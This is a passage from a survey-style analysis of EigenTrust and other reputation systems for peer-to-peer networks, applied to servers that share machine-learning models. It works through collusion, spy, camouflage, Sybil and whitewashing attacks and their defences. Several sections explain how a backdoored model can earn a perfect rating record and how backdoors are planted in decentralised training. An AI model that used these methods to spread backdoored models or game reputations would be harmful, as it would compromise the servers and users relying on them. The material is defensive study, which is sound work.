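The pull toward p works only if p favours honest peers. If a in the example stays at 0.2 but p gives all four peers equal shares, M1 and M2 end up with 65% of the trust. Ruderman argues that any attack-resistant system needs a trusted starting point, because without one an attacker could create a false copy of every user and rating, and the calculation could not distinguish the copy from the original. Karma3 Labs, in *Seed Trust & Confidence*, gives similar advice to users of a present-day version, using "seed trust" for p and "seed confidence" for a.

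Equal starting shares can be reasonable when participants are unlikely to collude. *EigenBench* (2025) starts with equal shares and uses EigenTrust to combine language models' judgements of one another. Its scores converge without a pull towards pre-trusted peers because every model gives every other at least a little trust, which isn't guaranteed in an open network.

Kamvar and colleagues suggest pre-trusting very few peers, such as the network's designers or its first members, who have little reason to destroy what they built. No pre-trusted peer must belong to a malicious group. The paper leaves better ways of choosing these peers to later research.

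Even honest pre-trusted peers distort the scores, because the pull towards them guarantees them at least a share a of all trust between them, whatever their record. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Eigentrust in Computing the Reputation of Social Agents*, Cotronei, Giuffrè and colleagues (2024) object that this changes honest peers' scores as well as malicious ones. Their method uses the ratings to identify likely colluders and reduces the trust those peers give one another. In their simulations of medium-sized networks, this changed honest peers' scores about a thousand times less than EigenTrust did. The distortion matters most when the exact scores are important. Some distortion is tolerable if the scores are used only to avoid the worst peers, and Cotronei and colleagues agree that EigenTrust detects malicious peers well.

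EigenTrust also ranks peers close to the pre-trusted ones above those further away, as Chiluka, Andrade and colleagues showed in *Personalizing EigenTrust in the Face of Communities and Centrality Attack* (2012). This ranking puts honest peers at a disadvantage if they belong to a community that rarely deals with the pre-trusted peers' community.

### Who does the calculation

A central server could compute the scores, but the peers can also do it themselves. In each round, a peer receives a contribution from everyone who has downloaded from it. Each contribution is the downloader's current score multiplied by its local trust in the peer. The peer adds these up, multiplies the total by 1 − a, and adds its share of the prior trust to get its new score. It then sends its own contributions to the peers it has downloaded from. In the example, H sends 0.8 of its score to P and 0.2 to M1.

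The peers repeat this until the scores barely change. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, that took fewer than ten rounds. Most peers have dealt with only a few others, so each round needs few messages.

A malicious peer that calculated its own trust score would report a high one. Kamvar and colleagues therefore assign the calculation to other peers, called score managers. To choose them, the network applies several hash functions to the identifier of the peer being scored, such as its internet address and port number. A hash function turns any input into an unpredictable but repeatable number. Each result is a point in an abstract space that the peers have divided among themselves, and the peer holding the region around that point becomes a score manager. Anyone who knows the identifier can repeat the hashing to find the managers. A manager that leaves the network passes its records to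 a neighbour in that space.

A peer looks up another peer's score by asking all of that peer's managers and accepting the majority answer. According to Kamvar and colleagues, a colluding group with more than about 40% of the network could influence the scores this way. Their simulations assume that the managers calculate correctly, so they don't test this risk.

The 40% figure isn't a sharp threshold. If 20% of all peers collude and each peer has three randomly assigned managers, about 10% of peers will have a colluding majority among their managers. If 40% collude, that share rises to 35%. With 20% colluding, using five managers per peer would reduce the share from 10% to about 6%, but the paper doesn't recommend a number of managers.

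The hashing is meant to stop peers from managing their accomplices' scores. A peer can't choose its region of the space, and Kamvar and colleagues say that a manager can't find out whose score it is computing. This secrecy looks weak against a colluding group, since its members know one another's identifiers and can hash them. If the identifier includes a port number, a malicious peer could also try different ports until most of its managers are accomplices. If a fifth of the network is colluding and each peer has three managers, this would take about ten attempts on average.

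Kamvar and colleagues present the scheme as one option among several, and the core algorithm works with any secure way of computing the scores. Honest managers ensure that the network combines the submitted ratings correctly, but the ratings themselves can still be dishonest.

### Choosing a source by its score

The simplest way to use the scores is to download from the most trusted peer that has the file. Kamvar and colleagues tested this in a simulated network of 20 honest peers. One peer gradually became the source for almost every request it could answer. Each download earned it another good rating, which raised its score and brought it more downloads. A different peer became dominant in each run, so an early lead seems to have mattered more than quality.

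They therefore recommend choosing at random, in proportion to trust. If several peers have the file, the chance of choosing peer i is

tᵢ / Σⱼ tⱼ

where the sum covers the peers that responded. In the same test, the peer that had taken over under the first rule now served 8% of requests, not far above an equal share of 5%. Both rules were equally good at avoiding bad files.

New peers start with a score of zero and would never be chosen under this formula. The downloader therefore picks a peer with zero trust 10% of the time. If the file is bad, the downloader removes that peer from the list and chooses again. The researchers settled on 10% from experience, as a compromise, because malicious peers can have zero trust too, and an attacker can fill that group with new identities.

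Suppose P in the example wants a file that H, M1, M2 and a newcomer all offer. It picks H 50% of the time, M1 22%, M2 18% and the newcomer 10%. Its first choice is therefore malicious 40% of the time, even though H has by far the highest score of the four. This is an extreme case, because the network is small and one of its two honest peers has been fooled, but it shows that choosing peers by score can be risky even when the ranking is right. A peer that gets a bad song only has to download another copy, but a server that loads a malicious model may not find out that it needs to choose again.

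The network can also reward trusted peers, for instance with faster downloads. Kamvar and colleagues saw this as a way to encourage people to share, since as many as a quarter of Gnutella's users shared nothing. It would also give honest users a reason to delete bad files they had downloaded by accident.

### Blending global and personal trust

A global score gives everyone the same view of a peer, but a peer may serve some people well and others badly. Each peer can therefore mix the global scores with its own local trust:

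t_personal = d · t + (1 − d) · c

Here c is the peer's own list of local trust values, and d sets the weight of the global scores. At d = 1 the peer uses only the global scores, and at d = 0 it relies only on its own experience.

Blending with d = 0.5 raises P's score for H from 0.328 to 0.664 and lowers its scores for M1 and M2 to 0.073 and 0.058. If all three offer a file, P picks a malicious peer 16% of the time instead of 44%.

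The blend lets a peer avoid someone who has treated it badly but treats others well, as Kamvar and colleagues say, though only indirectly. After ten bad files from M1, P's local trust in M1 is zero, as it was before they met, so M1 keeps its blended score of 0.073. P avoids M1 only to the extent that it prefers peers that have served it well. A server that wants to exclude a peer after a bad experience must also keep its own blocklist.

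The personal part matters more for models than for songs. A song with white noise in the middle is bad for everyone, but the honest model from the adult-themed server in the ModPair study is bad for most servers and probably good for a few. Its global score would reflect the majority's experience. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites evidence from Epinions, a site where users reviewed products and rated one another. A significant share of its users were controversial, which led Massa and Avesani to favour personal trust scores. They described the choice as a balance between a tyranny of the majority and echo chambers.

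Chiluka and colleagues let each user choose their own trusted peers from a social network, so the walk returns to different peers for different users. In their simulations, this version did better than EigenTrust across several patterns of exchange and attack. Users don't all have to agree on whom to trust first, but each must know some trustworthy peers.

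## Collusion, camouflage and rare harm against EigenTrust

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust on a simulated file-sharing network of 60 ordinary honest peers and three pre-trusted ones. They added attackers until attackers made up 70% of the network. The attackers connected to the ten best-connected peers and answered a large share of the most popular searches, which put them in a strong position. Honest peers also sent bad files by mistake 5% of the time.

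### Lone attackers and mutual praise

In the simplest attack, malicious peers always send bad files and give good ratings to any peer that sends them a bad file. These ratings help them little because they seldom download from one another. A colluding group arranges its ratings in advance. In the simulation, each member gave all its trust to the next member in a ring.

The ring hardly helped the attackers. With 40% of peers colluding, about 87% of downloads were bad when downloaders chose sources at random, and about 10% when they used EigenTrust. Honest mistakes account for about 5 percentage points of that 10%. The 87% far exceeds the attackers' share of the network, partly because downloaders who received a bad file tried again, and every failed attempt counted. Without pre-trusted peers, the ring raised the attackers' scores considerably.

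*New Metrics for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Donato, Paniccia and colleagues, 2007) reports similar results from a later simulation with 100 honest peers, five pre-trusted ones and a 2% error rate among honest peers. When colluding peers praised each other under EigenTrust, 10% of downloads were bad if colluders made up half the network and 15.5% if they made up 70%.

### How much trust a group can hold

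Mutual praise fails because a colluding group's total trust, B, depends on L, the trust that honest peers pass to it in a round. If members trust only one another, the group has B + L to pass around. A share a of this returns to the pre-trusted peers, none of whom belongs to the group. Once the scores settle, the total no longer changes, so

B = (1 − a)(B + L)

Solving for B gives the formula used earlier, B = (1 − a)L / a. B does not depend on the number of members or the ratings they give one another, so a group of two and a group of 2,000 hold the same total trust if honest peers pass them the same amount.

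L itself shrinks as the group takes trust away from honest peers. If honest peers misplace a share m of their trust, then L = m(1 − B), and

B = (1 − a)m / [a + (1 − a)m]

When m is 5%, the group gets 17% of all trust if a is 0.2, and 5% if a is 0.5. When a is low, small mistakes by honest peers therefore give the attackers a large score.

Raising a also lowers the trust scores of honest peers who are far from the pre-trusted ones. Suppose that in the four-peer example H gives its 20% to an honest newcomer instead of to M1, and the newcomer trusts only H.

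| a | Malicious pair's total | Honest newcomer's score, with no attack | Pre-trusted peer's score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.262 | 0.071 | 0.410 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.033 | 0.625 |
| 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.826 |

Going from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts the malicious total by three-quarters and the newcomer's score by about half, which may be worth it. Going from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the newcomer's remaining score by four-fifths.

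A network can also try to reduce L by making ratings harder to earn. *Internet 3.0* (2025) proposes a ranking for AI agents that hire one another, and tests it against a group of five to ten agents that mostly call each other. A ranking based only on how often agents are used gave this group the most weight. A ranking that also used measured competence, speed, cost and risk gave it much less. This helps only if the measurements reflect the harm that matters.

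### Camouflage

Attackers can increase L by sending some good files. Kamvar and colleagues simulated 20 colluding peers alongside 53 honest ones and varied the share of good files the attackers sent from 0% to 90%. (Their paper defines this variable, f, as the share of bad files, but its results treat it as the share of good ones. Fan, Liu and colleagues, in *EigenTrust++* (2012), define it as the share of good files, and so do the figures here.)

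The attack did the most damage when malicious peers sent 50% good files, and 28% of all downloads were then bad. This may be because EigenTrust's local rating is the number of good exchanges minus the number of bad ones. A peer that sends 30% good files loses four points in every ten exchanges on average, so most of its downloaders soon give it no trust. At 50%, its rating hovers around zero, and at any moment almost half of its regular downloaders rate it positively. Above 50%, more downloaders trust it, but it sends them fewer bad files.

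Kamvar and colleagues argue that camouflage demands a lot from attackers. When 30% of their files were good, attackers had to provide 1,850 good downloads to get 5,000 bad ones accepted, which meant keeping a stock of good files and helping the network they wanted to disrupt. This argument is much weaker for models, because a backdoored classifier already works well on ordinary posts and an attacker can make one by altering a copy of somebody else's model.

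### Spies who vouch for others

Some attackers can act as spies, who send only good files and give all their trust to accomplices who send only bad ones. Downloaders never have a reason to complain about the spies. EigenTrust assumes that peers who provide good files also rate honestly, so it gives the spies' ratings full weight.

Kamvar and colleagues simulated 63 honest peers and 40 attackers, divided between spies and accomplices in various proportions. The attackers achieved 5,000 bad downloads while providing about 400 good uploads, whereas camouflage required more than 1,000 good uploads for the same number of bad downloads. The comparison somewhat favours spies, because this test had twice as many attackers as the camouflage test. EigenTrust still did better than random choice at every proportion of spies to accomplices tested.

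*Applicability of Trust Management Algorithm in C2C services* (2023) found the same weaknesses when it applied EigenTrust to services that consumers sell to one another. EigenTrust handled lone attackers and simple collusion, but when attackers cheated only some of the time or used spies, their trust scores rose after the attack began.

Donato and colleagues first tried to detect the group by following ratings backwards. If neither spies nor accomplices ever praise an honest peer, a walk that starts at the pre-trusted peers and goes from each peer to those that praised it will never reach the group. Attackers can evade this test by praising some honest peers, but that weakens their attack because it lets trust leave the group. When attackers made up 25% of the network, bad downloads under plain EigenTrust fell from 39% to 15% if the accomplices praised honest peers.

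Their more successful repair uses the complaints that EigenTrust discards. It gives each peer a "badness" score:

badnessᵢ = Σⱼ dⱼᵢ tⱼ

Here dⱼᵢ is the share of peer j's negative ratings that goes to peer i, and tⱼ is j's EigenTrust score. Complaints from trusted peers therefore count most. A peer's "dishonesty" is the sum of the badness scores of the peers it has rated, presumably counting only those it has praised. Spies have no badness, but their praise for accomplices gives them high dishonesty scores. The system withholds trust from peers whose scores are above a threshold.

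The table gives the percentage of downloads that were bad. In the last two columns, the peers that send bad files rate others honestly.

| Attackers' share | Spies, EigenTrust | Spies, with repair | Honest raters, EigenTrust | Honest raters, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 3% | 9% | 5% |
| 25% | 39% | 3% | 22% | 6% |
| 50% | 56% | 2% | 30% | 8% |
| 70% | 60% | 2% | 42% | 12% |

The repair works well against attackers who lie in their ratings, but it assumes that trusted peers notice bad files and report them. It also needs a well-chosen threshold. Setting it to the average score penalised many honest peers when attackers were few, while a tuned threshold kept such mistakes below 3%. A real network would have to tune the threshold without knowing who the attackers were.

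### One infected file in a hundred

Kamvar and colleagues also describe an attacker who sends a virus in one file out of every hundred and good files the rest of the time. They say that EigenTrust does not address this attack. In their view, the main problem at the time was the large number of fake files, and few people used these networks to share programs. For model sharing, the rare attack matters more than a large number of fakes, because a single malicious model can do lasting damage.

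EigenTrust gives this attacker more trust than an honest peer that makes mistakes 5% of the time, even if the downloader notices the virus and rates it correctly. After 100 exchanges with one downloader, the attacker's rating is 99 − 1 = 98, while the honest peer's is 95 − 5 = 90. In simulations by Fan and colleagues, colluding peers that sent 90% good files ended up with higher scores than honest ones.

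Ratings could account for the severity of harm. If an infected file counted as 100 bad exchanges, the attacker's rating would be 99 − 100 = −1, which EigenTrust treats as zero. But the downloader would have to recognise the infection and distinguish it from an ordinary mistake. If every bad file counted as 100, the honest peer's rating would be 95 − 500 = −405, and it would lose all its trust too.

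A backdoored model is even harder for EigenTrust to deal with. The virus sender has to limit how many infected files it sends, because each one might earn it a bad rating. The model's sender can put the backdoor in every copy, because the backdoor causes harm only when the model receives a rare input. A hundred servers could take the model, test it on ordinary posts and each rate the exchange as good. The attacker would then have a perfect record and a backdoor on all hundred servers that it could use at any time.

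The ratings might not fall even after the attack. An administrator who sees an abusive post get through may not know which of several models let it pass, and averaging the models hides the source completely. If the administrator does identify the sender, EigenTrust subtracts one point, so a sender with 30 good exchanges would still have a score of 29.

Donato and colleagues' repair does not help here either, because without complaints the sender's badness score is zero, and so are the dishonesty scores of the peers that praise it. A server has to limit this kind of harm itself before it uses a model.

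### Reputation built and then spent

An attacker can also behave well until it has a good reputation and then misbehave. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* calls this oscillation, since an attacker can do it repeatedly. EigenTrust's local ratings weight old and recent exchanges equally. A peer that has sent a server 100 good files can follow them with 99 bad ones and still have a positive rating.

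Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu, in *TrustGuard* (2005), address this by tracking behaviour over time. For each interval, their system calculates

trust = αR + βH + γ(R − H)

Here R is the peer's rating in the current interval and H is an average over its past intervals. The last term reacts to sudden change, and its weight γ is larger when behaviour gets worse than when it improves. In one experiment, α was 0.2, β was 0.8, and γ was 0.2 for a fall and 0.05 for a rise. One entirely bad interval then lowers the score of a peer with a perfect record from 1 to 0.6, while one good interval raises the score of a peer with an entirely bad record from 0 to 0.25.

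Srivatsa and colleagues measured an attacker's net loss as the average of how well it behaved minus how much trust it received. The attacker loses when it behaves better than its score and gains when it behaves worse. They simulated attackers that switched between good and bad behaviour every ten intervals. When the system remembered 5, 10 and 15 intervals, the losses were in the ratio 0.63 : 1 : 3.02. When it ignored history, the loss was close to zero.

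An attacker that knows how long the memory is can time its behaviour to match. A longer memory slows this attack, and TrustGuard limits the storage needed by summarising older intervals more coarsely. Eight stored numbers can cover 256 intervals, or more than eight months at one interval a day.

TrustGuard depends on every peer having a certified identity, on messages getting through despite malicious peers, and on a trusted third party to settle disputes over the signed proofs that two peers dealt with each other. Even if a network provided all this, the system would respond only after someone noticed the bad behaviour. It discourages repeated cheating but may not deter an attacker who needs to strike only once.

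### Wrong ratings and false accusations

The original EigenTrust simulations assumed that honest peers always rate correctly. Fan and colleagues instead simulated peers that provided good files but sometimes gave false ratings. When 40% of those peers' ratings were false and attackers made up 10–30% of the network, EigenTrust did worse than choosing sources at random. Model-sharing servers that test on few posts would also give many wrong ratings by accident.

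EigenTrust++ gives more weight to raters whose past ratings resemble one's own. For peers u and v, it calculates

sim(u, v) = 1 − √[Σ_w (r_uw − r_vw)² / n]

The sum covers the n peers that both have dealt with, and r_uw is u's average rating of peer w, from −1 to 1. Suppose an honest peer's average ratings of three others are 0.9, 0.8 and −1. A spy gives the first two the same ratings but rates the third, its accomplice, 1. Their similarity is 1 − √(4/3) = −0.15, which the system treats as zero, so the honest peer ignores the spy's opinions.

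EigenTrust++ also limits how trust spreads. It passes trust to a peer only if that peer's links to others already taking part are strong enough. Similarity makes up 85% of a link's strength and local trust 15%. In simulations, EigenTrust++ let through clearly fewer bad files than EigenTrust in camouflage and spy attacks, and about as many in simpler attacks.

Srivatsa and colleagues had already used the same similarity measure in TrustGuard. In their simulations, it remained effective even when many peers colluded. Weighting ratings by the rater's own trust score, as EigenTrust does, was very sensitive to collusion even when there were few attackers.

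The measure assumes that honest peers rate the same partners alike, which is reasonable when they share songs. When they share models, an adult-themed server and a server for schoolteachers would disagree about many partners and ignore each other's ratings, including accurate warnings about an attacker. The measure also covers only partners that both peers have dealt with. A spy that rates those partners honestly has perfect similarity and can recommend an accomplice that the other peer has never dealt with.

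EigenTrust++ also replaces the local rating with the proportion of exchanges that were good, which may help camouflaged attackers. A peer that sends 30% good files then gets a rating of 0.3 before scaling, whereas the original rule would soon give it zero. The similarity weights have to offset this advantage.

Attackers can use ratings to harm honest peers as well as to help one another. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025), a survey, distinguishes groups that boost their own members from groups that slander others. EigenTrust offers some protection against slander because it counts negative totals as zero. A peer that never trusted its victim has no trust to withdraw, so M1 and M2 could give P a thousand bad ratings without changing P's score.

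A trusted accuser can do more harm. If H gave P false bad ratings until H's total for P reached zero, P would immediately lose 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.328 = 0.21, about half of its score. *Flow-based reputation* (2012) analyses a similar system and finds that the harm from a false low rating is proportional to the accuser's reputation. An attacker therefore benefits from earning trust before making false accusations.

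Systems that act on complaints give up part of EigenTrust's protection. Under Donato and colleagues' repair, a group of trusted spies could make an honest peer look bad and everyone who praised it look dishonest. Donato and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.

### Honest peers marked down

Defences against collusion can also harm honest peers whom nobody has accused. Cotronei and colleagues found that honest agents' scores were distorted more in small networks. With 20% of agents colluding, EigenTrust's scores differed from what they would have been without the colluders by 1.6% overall among 1,000 agents, and by about 7% among 50. The researchers' own method had errors of about 0.002% and 0.2%. In these tests, EigenTrust pre-trusted every agent that the detection step had not flagged, so the errors could differ with only a few pre-trusted peers.

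The method flags agents that give each other high trust but receive little from everyone else. This describes M1 and M2 well, but it could also describe two honest servers that serve the same unusual community and seldom exchange models with others. Spies can escape detection because honest peers trust them.

The method also flagged many honest agents when there were several separate colluding groups. In *Using Trust and Reputation for Detecting Groups of Colluded Agents*, Cotronei, Giuffrè and colleagues (2024) measured its precision, the share of flagged agents that were colluding. In a network of 10,000 agents, precision ranged from 0.15 when colluders were few to 0.77 when they made up 25% of the network. At 0.77, a method that caught all 2,500 colluders would also flag about 750 honest agents.

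The new method groups agents into clusters by how much they trust one another. It then removes clusters whose average reputation is at or below a threshold, recalculates the scores and repeats until every remaining cluster is above it. This raised precision to between 0.89 and 0.98. With 25% of agents colluding, precision was 0.97, which would mean about 77 honest agents flagged instead of 750.

The method needs all the ratings in one place, and someone has to choose the number of clusters and the threshold. A small change in the threshold can change which agents are removed. In the paper's example with eight agents, a colluding pair and an unsuspected pair both started with an average reputation of 0.12. The threshold was 0.11, so both survived the first round. Removing another colluding pair then lowered the remaining colluding pair's average to 0.10 and raised the unsuspected pair's to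 0.14, so the threshold separated them correctly. With a threshold of 0.13, the method would have removed both pairs in the first round.

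## Fake identities and fresh starts

The EigenTrust simulations gave attackers a fixed share of the network. In an open network, anyone can join as many times as they like, so an attacker can choose its own share by creating many identities, which is called a Sybil attack. John Douceur showed in 2002 that, except under unrealistic assumptions, Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority to certify identities.

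Extra identities help an attacker wherever the share of peers it controls matters. If an attacker adds 50 fake servers to a network of 50 honest ones, an honest server that draws two partners at random has a 76% chance of getting at least one fake. EigenTrust's score managers have the same weakness. An attacker facing 1,000 honest peers needs 667 fakes to reach the 40% share that worried Kamvar and colleagues. Extra identities don't help a colluding group gain trust through mutual praise, because the bound on the group's total trust doesn't depend on its size.

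### What newcomers must put up with

An attacker can also use identities one at a time, dropping each once it has a bad reputation and returning under a new name. This is called whitewashing, and it means a network must choose how to treat strangers. A simple game from Loiseau's (2016) lecture slides, *Network Economics*, illustrates the dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 1 point each. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 2, and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, both get 0.

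If everyone trusts newcomers, a whitewasher can cheat under a fresh name in every round and gain 2 points each time, while honest players get 1. If established players instead cheat each newcomer once before accepting it, a whitewasher loses 1 point, gains 2 and starts again. That averages 0.5 points a round, so playing honestly earns more. But every honest newcomer also loses a point on arrival.

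Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*, call this "paying dues" and prove that no stable pattern of behaviour can sustain significantly more cooperation. Their proof assumes a large population that meets in random pairs, players with finite lives who can change identity, and a small but lasting chance of mistakes.

EigenTrust treats a bad record like no record, so an exposed attacker gains no score by rejoining under a new name. However, a server that keeps its own blocklist won't recognise the attacker under that name, so a new identity is more useful to attackers when servers keep better records of bad peers.

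### Flooding the 10% allowance

Suppose five honest newcomers offer a file. Under EigenTrust's 10% allowance for peers with zero trust, each gets 2% of first choices. If an attacker adds 95 fakes offering the same file, the fakes get 9.5% between them and each honest newcomer gets 0.1%. Each newcomer's average wait to be chosen first rises from 50 requests to 1,000.

The allowance also limits the damage to about one bad file for every ten requests. That rate is tolerable when people share songs, but not when servers share models. A server that filled three partner places a week by this rule would have a 95% chance of accepting at least one fake's model within ten weeks. Once a backdoored model had earned the fake a good rating, the fake would have ordinary trust and no longer need the allowance.

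### Copying the whole network

Cheng and Friedman showed in 2005 that fake identities are a problem for many reputation systems besides EigenTrust. They considered rules that calculate reputations from a network of ratings. A rule is symmetric if it uses only the pattern of ratings, so renaming the peers doesn't change the scores. They proved that under any symmetric rule, apart from trivial ones such as giving everyone the same score, fake identities can let an attacker catch up with a peer that ranked above it.

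Suppose peer A ranks above the attacker, M. M creates a fake counterpart for every peer in the network and has the fakes rate one another exactly as the originals do. The network then has two identical halves with no ratings between them. Swapping the names of the two halves leaves the pattern of ratings unchanged, so a symmetric rule gives A and its copy the same score. Because M controls the copy, M has an identity that ranks level with A.

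This construction needs as many fakes as there are peers, and M has to know everyone's ratings. Limiting the number of fakes doesn't solve the problem, though. According to Loiseau's slides, the theorem holds even if the attacker can add only one identity.

The theorem does not apply to a rule that treats some peer differently from the rest. If a server calculates scores by following ratings outwards from itself, it never reaches the copied half of the network, so every copy scores zero. EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers also break the symmetry.

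A rule that escapes the theorem can still be unsafe. In the earlier four-peer example, M1 would score 0.066 if it had no accomplice and rated nobody. By creating M2 and exchanging trust with it, M1 raises its score to 0.146. *Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils* (Liu, Parkes and Seuken, 2016) proves that when the random walk always restarts from one peer, as it does here, the attacker's best strategy is to set up this loop with a single fake and withdraw its ratings of everyone else. If the walk can restart from any peer, more fakes help because more of the restarts land on them. With 100 honest peers and 900 fakes, nine restarts in ten land on a fake.

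### Counting only the first visit

The loop raises a peer's score because EigenTrust counts how much time the walker spends at that peer. Liu and colleagues propose personalised hitting time, the probability that a walker starting from the receiver reaches a peer at least once before the walk ends. Return visits don't count, so a peer can't raise its score by sending the walker round in a loop.

In the four-peer example, with a 20% chance of stopping at each step, P gives H a score of 0.8 and M1 a score of 0.262. M1's score is the same whether or not M2 exists. M1 can still lower other peers' scores by withdrawing its ratings of them, but only by a limited amount. If the receiver gives M1 a score of 0.3, and M1 would give another peer a score of 0.5, the withdrawal lowers that peer's score by at most 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

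The proof covers only the score of the attacker's main identity. M2 still scores 0.21, because a walker that reaches M1 goes on to M2 four times out of five. Liu and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that attackers deal with others only under their main identity. That assumption doesn't suit model sharing, where an attacker can offer a model under every name it has.

Their simulations still show how much the loop matters. Among 500 agents that had each dealt with 50 others, one fake identity raised an attacker about 70 places under the ordinary personalised score, while hitting time prevented almost all such gains. Liu and colleagues then gave each attacker ten fakes and measured how often the partners chosen by honest agents performed well. Hitting time gave the best results once attackers exceeded 4% of agents in sparsely connected networks, or 10% in dense ones. With fewer attackers,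 other methods did slightly better, and in dense networks the best was a plain average of everyone's ratings.

Calculating every hitting-time score exactly takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of peers. Estimating the scores by simulating random walks is much faster. Liu and colleagues' bound implies that about 22,000 walks are enough to estimate a score of 0.05 to within a tenth of its value with 95% confidence. A small server could easily run that many.

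### Trust as a flow through pipes

Maximum flow is another way to score peers from one server's viewpoint. It treats each rating as the capacity of a pipe. A peer's score is the largest amount that could flow to it from that server.

Suppose receiver R gives M a rating of 3 and X a rating of 1, and M gives X a rating of 3. M scores 3, and X scores 4, with 1 coming directly from R and 3 through M. M can't raise its own score by creating fake identities, because any trust that reaches them has already passed through M. But M can transfer its rating of X to a fake identity that nobody trusts. X's score then falls to 1, below M's 3.

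Loiseau's slides accordingly list maximum flow as safe against a peer raising its own score but not against it improving its rank. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes maximum flow as safe against both, which the example contradicts. Loiseau also lists PathRank, which scores a peer by the best single path to it, as safe against both. A peer on X's best path already ranks above X, so it gains nothing by cutting the path. However, PathRank ignores agreement among several raters.

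Maximum flow has a worse problem when an attacker can profit from every identity. If M rates a hundred fakes at 3 each, they all score 3, because R calculates the flow to each peer separately. Three of these fakes could fill all the places in a ModPair vote, as servers with copied vectors can.

### How many strangers one peer can vouch for

This problem arises whenever trust is transitive, meaning that a server trusts strangers on the word of peers it already trusts. Seuken and Parkes (2011), in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, studied it in networks where peers do jobs for one another and scores track work done minus work received. They made four assumptions about the scoring rule:

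- Peers with no dealings don't affect anyone else's score.
- From the receiver's viewpoint, renaming the other peers changes nothing.
- One good report can raise a stranger's score.
- Nobody gains by misreporting work.

They concluded that any such rule lets an attacker's fake identities receive work without doing any. Suppose R trusts M, and a real stranger, K, does a job for M. M reports the job, K's score rises, and R does a job for K in return. M can file the same report about a fake identity, and R can't tell the difference. Scoring from R's own viewpoint defeats the copying attack but doesn't prevent this one.

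Stannat and colleagues object that M must first do real work to earn R's trust. They call an attack "strongly beneficial" if the attacker's gain grows without limit relative to what it puts in. Once they count M's work, the 2011 proof no longer shows that such an attack exists. Seuken and Parkes agreed when Stannat and colleagues contacted them.

The impossibility result holds again if we also assume that adding another fake doesn't lower the scores of the existing ones, as is the case with maximum flow. M can then do a fixed amount of work and vouch for as many fakes as it likes. *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust* (Seuken and Parkes, 2014) had already reached much the same conclusion with the attacker's initial work included.

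The 2014 paper also proposes fixing this by letting trust run out. Suppose M has done ten jobs for R. Once R has done ten jobs for strangers M recommended, it stops accepting M's recommendations until M does more work. This prevents unlimited gains, but M's fakes still get ten jobs, and an honest newcomer that M recommends afterwards gets none. Seuken and Parkes prove that some gain of this kind is unavoidable if trust is transitive at all and their other assumptions hold. A stricter version deducts each job from M's own score. That removes the gain but gives honest peers a reason not to report good work by others.

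Stannat and colleagues set out conditions that rule out strongly beneficial attacks, at least as measured by reputation. The main one is that all the fakes one peer introduces directly must share the score that a single fake would have received. Trust passed along a chain of fakes must also add up to a finite total. Many scores that use random walks meet these conditions. Honest newcomers introduced by the same peer must also share a score, so some get less trust than they deserve.

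Stannat and colleagues point out that an attacker can use personalised PageRank reputation scores to obtain unlimited work, even though the scores can't exceed 1. The guarantees also suit model sharing poorly because they assume that all work is of equal quality and that attackers want a lot of it, whereas a false server may need others to accept only one backdoored model.

### Making identities scarce

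A network can instead charge an entry fee for each new identity. In Loiseau's game, a cheat gains 1 point per round by changing names, so a fee slightly above 1 removes the incentive. Honest newcomers could then receive full trust immediately, but Friedman and Resnick note that a fee excludes people who expect little benefit from joining. They also describe using standard encryption to create free pseudonyms that their owners can't replace, though someone would still have to make sure that nobody collected two.

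A network could require new members to solve a computational puzzle or a CAPTCHA, which Traupman describes as a way to stop automated registration of hundreds of accounts. Computational puzzles favour people with fast computers. A puzzle that takes a volunteer's Raspberry Pi an hour would take a machine a thousand times faster less than four seconds.

Such costs discourage Sybil attacks but do not prevent them, according to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*. It notes that two identities are enough to control a three-way ModPair vote or to attack anonymity in Tor, a network that hides its users' locations.

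An attacker can create many identities but will struggle to get many honest people to befriend them, as Yu explains in *Distributed Computing Column 43*. SybilGuard uses this difficulty to limit how many fakes a network accepts. It depends on friendships strong enough for people to exchange encryption keys outside the network, and the survey warns that users may have few such friends in the network. Ordinary follower links are far weaker evidence, as the Fediverse's spam campaigns showed. Links between administrators who know each other would be better, but a small honest community with few outside contacts could look much like a cluster of fakes.

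In a credit network, a peer that vouches for another agrees to pay for whatever the other consumes. Seuken and Parkes explain that attackers therefore gain nothing by vouching for their own fake identities, because they would have to pay for what those identities consume. Applying this to model sharing would require putting a price on the damage from a bad model.

### Fake peers in decentralised training

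Fake identities run by one attacker may be detectable because they send similar models. FoolsGold, a defence for training with a central coordinator, gives less weight to participants whose updates are too alike. Without a coordinator, each peer sees only its neighbours' models, and an attacker can spread out its fake identities so that few peers see more than one.

Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023), in *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, studied this attack and built a defence called SybilWall. Each peer keeps a signed running total of the models it has produced and sends it to its neighbours, along with the total of one other peer, usually one nearby. A receiver can then notice that its neighbour's total closely matches that of a distant peer, and give the neighbour's model less weight. The signatures prevent peers from altering the totals they pass on.

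The SybilWall experiments used 99 honest peers, each with at most eight neighbours and an uneven share of the training data. The four datasets contained handwritten digits, clothing, colour photographs and house numbers. The attacker either swapped the labels of two classes or planted a backdoor.

On the clothing images, with an average of one fake neighbour per honest peer, SybilWall suppressed label swapping and had the highest accuracy under that attack. With four fake neighbours per peer, most methods failed, but FoolsGold and SybilWall still worked. SybilWall was the only method consistently among the best.

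SybilWall was less successful against backdoors, which it slowed but did not stop in runs of up to 1,450 rounds. Werthenbach and Pouwelse suggest stopping training once accuracy levels off, before the backdoor becomes effective. Combining SybilWall with a median rule kept the backdoor's success low but reduced accuracy. Adding fake identities generally made attacks less successful, because it gave SybilWall more matching models to find. SybilWall can't detect a lone attacker, because no other model matches the attacker's.

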